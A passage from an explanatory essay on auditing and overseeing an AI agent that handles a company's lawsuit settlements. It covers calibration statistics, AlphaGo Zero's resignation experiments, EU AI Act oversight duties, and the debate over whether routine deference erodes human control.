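| 50% | about 45 |
| 40% | about 20 |

If a third of the company's 20 judgments a year concerned claims the agent had given a probability of about 70%, collecting 170 such judgments would take about 25 years. Pooling all the forecasts is faster, and would usually detect an agent that overstated the probability of every claim by ten percentage points within 140 to 195 judgments, depending on the forecasts. That would still take seven to ten years, and the vendor will have replaced the model long before then.

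The company can get results sooner by pooling its records with those of other companies that use the same agent. It can also ask the agent to forecast earlier events, such as a judge's ruling on a motion or the other side's next offer, although an agent that forecasts these well may still forecast judgments poorly. Wehmeyer suggests testing agents on past cases with known outcomes before using them. For lawsuits, the company would have to choose cases whose outcomes the model could not have learned in training.

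The last condition in clause 6 is a compromise that mainly catches large errors. If the agent gives 40 claims a 70% chance each, the expected number of wins is 28, and the company suspends deference at 22 or fewer. An accurate agent would reach that point about 3% of the time. The chance of suspension would be 31% if the true success rate were 60%, and 79% if it were 50%. Using a fresh block of 40 claims each time limits false alarms. If the company instead tested the same growing record five times at equal intervals, each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to about 14%.

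### Switching resignation off in one game out of ten

Even a long log lacks the trial results of claims that settled. DeepMind had a similar gap in its data when it trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. To save computing time, the program resigned games it rated as clearly lost, so DeepMind couldn't tell from those games whether it could still have won.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues solved this by switching resignation off in 10% of the self-play games and playing them to the end. They could then count the games that the program would have resigned but went on to win. The training system automatically adjusted the resignation threshold to keep the share of such mistakes below 5%. Each round of training had 25,000 games, so about 2,500 supplied this evidence.

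Olsen's (2017) script *resign_analysis.py* does a similar check for Leela Zero, an open-source Go program. It uses only games played with resignation turned off and counts the resignations that would have been wrong at thresholds from 50% down to 1%. It can also search for the highest threshold that keeps the rate of wrong resignations below a chosen limit. The script calculates this rate by dividing by all the games it analyses, including those in which nobody would have resigned. Dividing by all offers could be misleading for settlements. If a company received 100 offers and accepted 20, 5 of them wrongly, its error rate would be 5% of offers but 25% of acceptances.

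The building supplier could copy DeepMind by refusing one in ten of the offers its policy favours accepting. An extra game of Go takes a little computing time, but refusing a settlement can cost the principal a large sum. If accepting is worth 15,000 more than a trial on average, refusing 4 of the company's 40 settlements a year would cost 60,000 and produce at most four results. A lawyer could not do this without the client's agreement, and an insurer that refused a reasonable settlement as an experiment might have to pay the whole award. The other side would also bear the costs of a trial it had tried to avoid.

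Randomising only when accepting and refusing are nearly equal in value is easier to defend. Saketos and colleagues point out that neither choice adds *regret* (extra cost compared with the best rule) at an exact tie. The company could toss a coin whenever an offer is within 3,000 of the continuation value. If the differences are spread evenly over that range, they average 1,500. The coin picks the worse answer half the time, so the average cost is about 750 per offer. Even if the agent's estimates are much too high, the coin should add little to the losses, because following the agent would have meant refusing about half of those offers anyway.

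The results would cover only close calls, so they could not show whether the company was selling its strongest claims too cheaply. The company should also allow for its attitude to risk when deciding what counts as a tie.

A cheaper option is to assign claims at random among several managers. If one settles far more often than another, the difference in their overall results is evidence about the claims that only the first would have settled. Researchers used similar differences between bail judges to estimate outcomes that nobody had observed. The method needs many cases, but nobody has to refuse an offer that looks good.

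### Duties under the EU AI Act

The law will soon require some companies to keep records and provide for overrides. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation", and to stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse the legal effects of naming this bias in the Act. Article 14 has no similar warning about algorithm aversion.

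Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, according to Agent Liability EU's *Documenting AI agent risk management for compliance*. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* adds that organisations using these systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they work and keep the logs for at least six months. Many lawsuits last longer than that, so a company that wants to audit an agent's forecasts should keep them for years.

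*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says an organisation chart is not enough to prove oversight. It asks for evidence that includes a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, a trigger for intervention and a route for escalating problems. The building supplier's policy would provide most of this if names were added.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. For most systems already in use by then, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

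The Act covers only some decisions about offers. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples of Annex III uses, with an exception for systems that do not materially influence the outcome. An employer's system for choosing which applicants receive job offers and a bank's system for scoring loan applicants would probably both count as high-risk. The listed uses do not include playing chess or buying packaging.

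Lawsuits are harder to classify, because Annex III also covers the administration of justice. The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* mostly concern tools for courts, such as systems that draft judgments. A recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, extends the category to dispute-resolution bodies whose decisions have legal effects for the parties. An arbitration body's tool for applying the law to a dispute could therefore be high-risk. A company's settlement agent advises only one side and resembles none of the Commission's examples, so it probably falls outside the category.

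Requiring a person to approve each decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, according to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, though authorities will probably follow them. For a high-risk system, Article 14 would also restrict the deference policy. A bank could require staff to give a reason for every override. But a policy that allowed overrides only on listed grounds, as clause 4 does, would be hard to reconcile with the power under Article 14 to disregard the output in any particular situation.

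### Whether routine deference erodes human control

A manager who follows the agent on nearly every claim gets little practice at valuing claims, and after several years may no longer notice when the agent is wrong. Even if each decision to follow the agent is sensible, together they can leave the company unable to manage without it. Some people also think that humans should keep making certain decisions even if an AI system would decide better.

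In November 2026 technology executives argued publicly about whether society as a whole should defer to AI. Madison Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters reason much as one might about offers. They say that once the evidence shows self-driving cars are safer, people should drive far less, and that refusing to hand over control can become irrational or even unethical. Critics see a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

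Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

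Answering a settlement offer is a task in Amodei's sense. The worry remains, because an AI system that completes enough tasks can end up with a lot of influence. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. That could happen even if no AI system held formal power.

A defender of the building supplier's policy can reply that an audited and revocable rule is a form of control. The finance director chose the limits, can read the log and can withdraw the agent's authority at any time. People accept similar arrangements when they sign a power of attorney or tell a broker to sell shares at a set price. Requiring a person to make every decision does not guarantee control if that person has no time to check the agent's work.

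This reply is convincing only if the company could take the decisions back. That requires people who can still value a claim. Asking the manager for an estimate before showing them the agent's helps preserve that skill, and the company could also have the manager decide a few claims a year without the agent. Someone independent of the vendor should carry out the audit.

The reply is stronger for purchasing than for lawsuits. A company that places thousands of orders a year can quickly check the agent's prices against other quotes and withdraw the agent's authority before losing much. The building supplier might not detect a ten-point error for seven years or more, and until then it would control the agent mainly through the limits it had set on the agent's authority.
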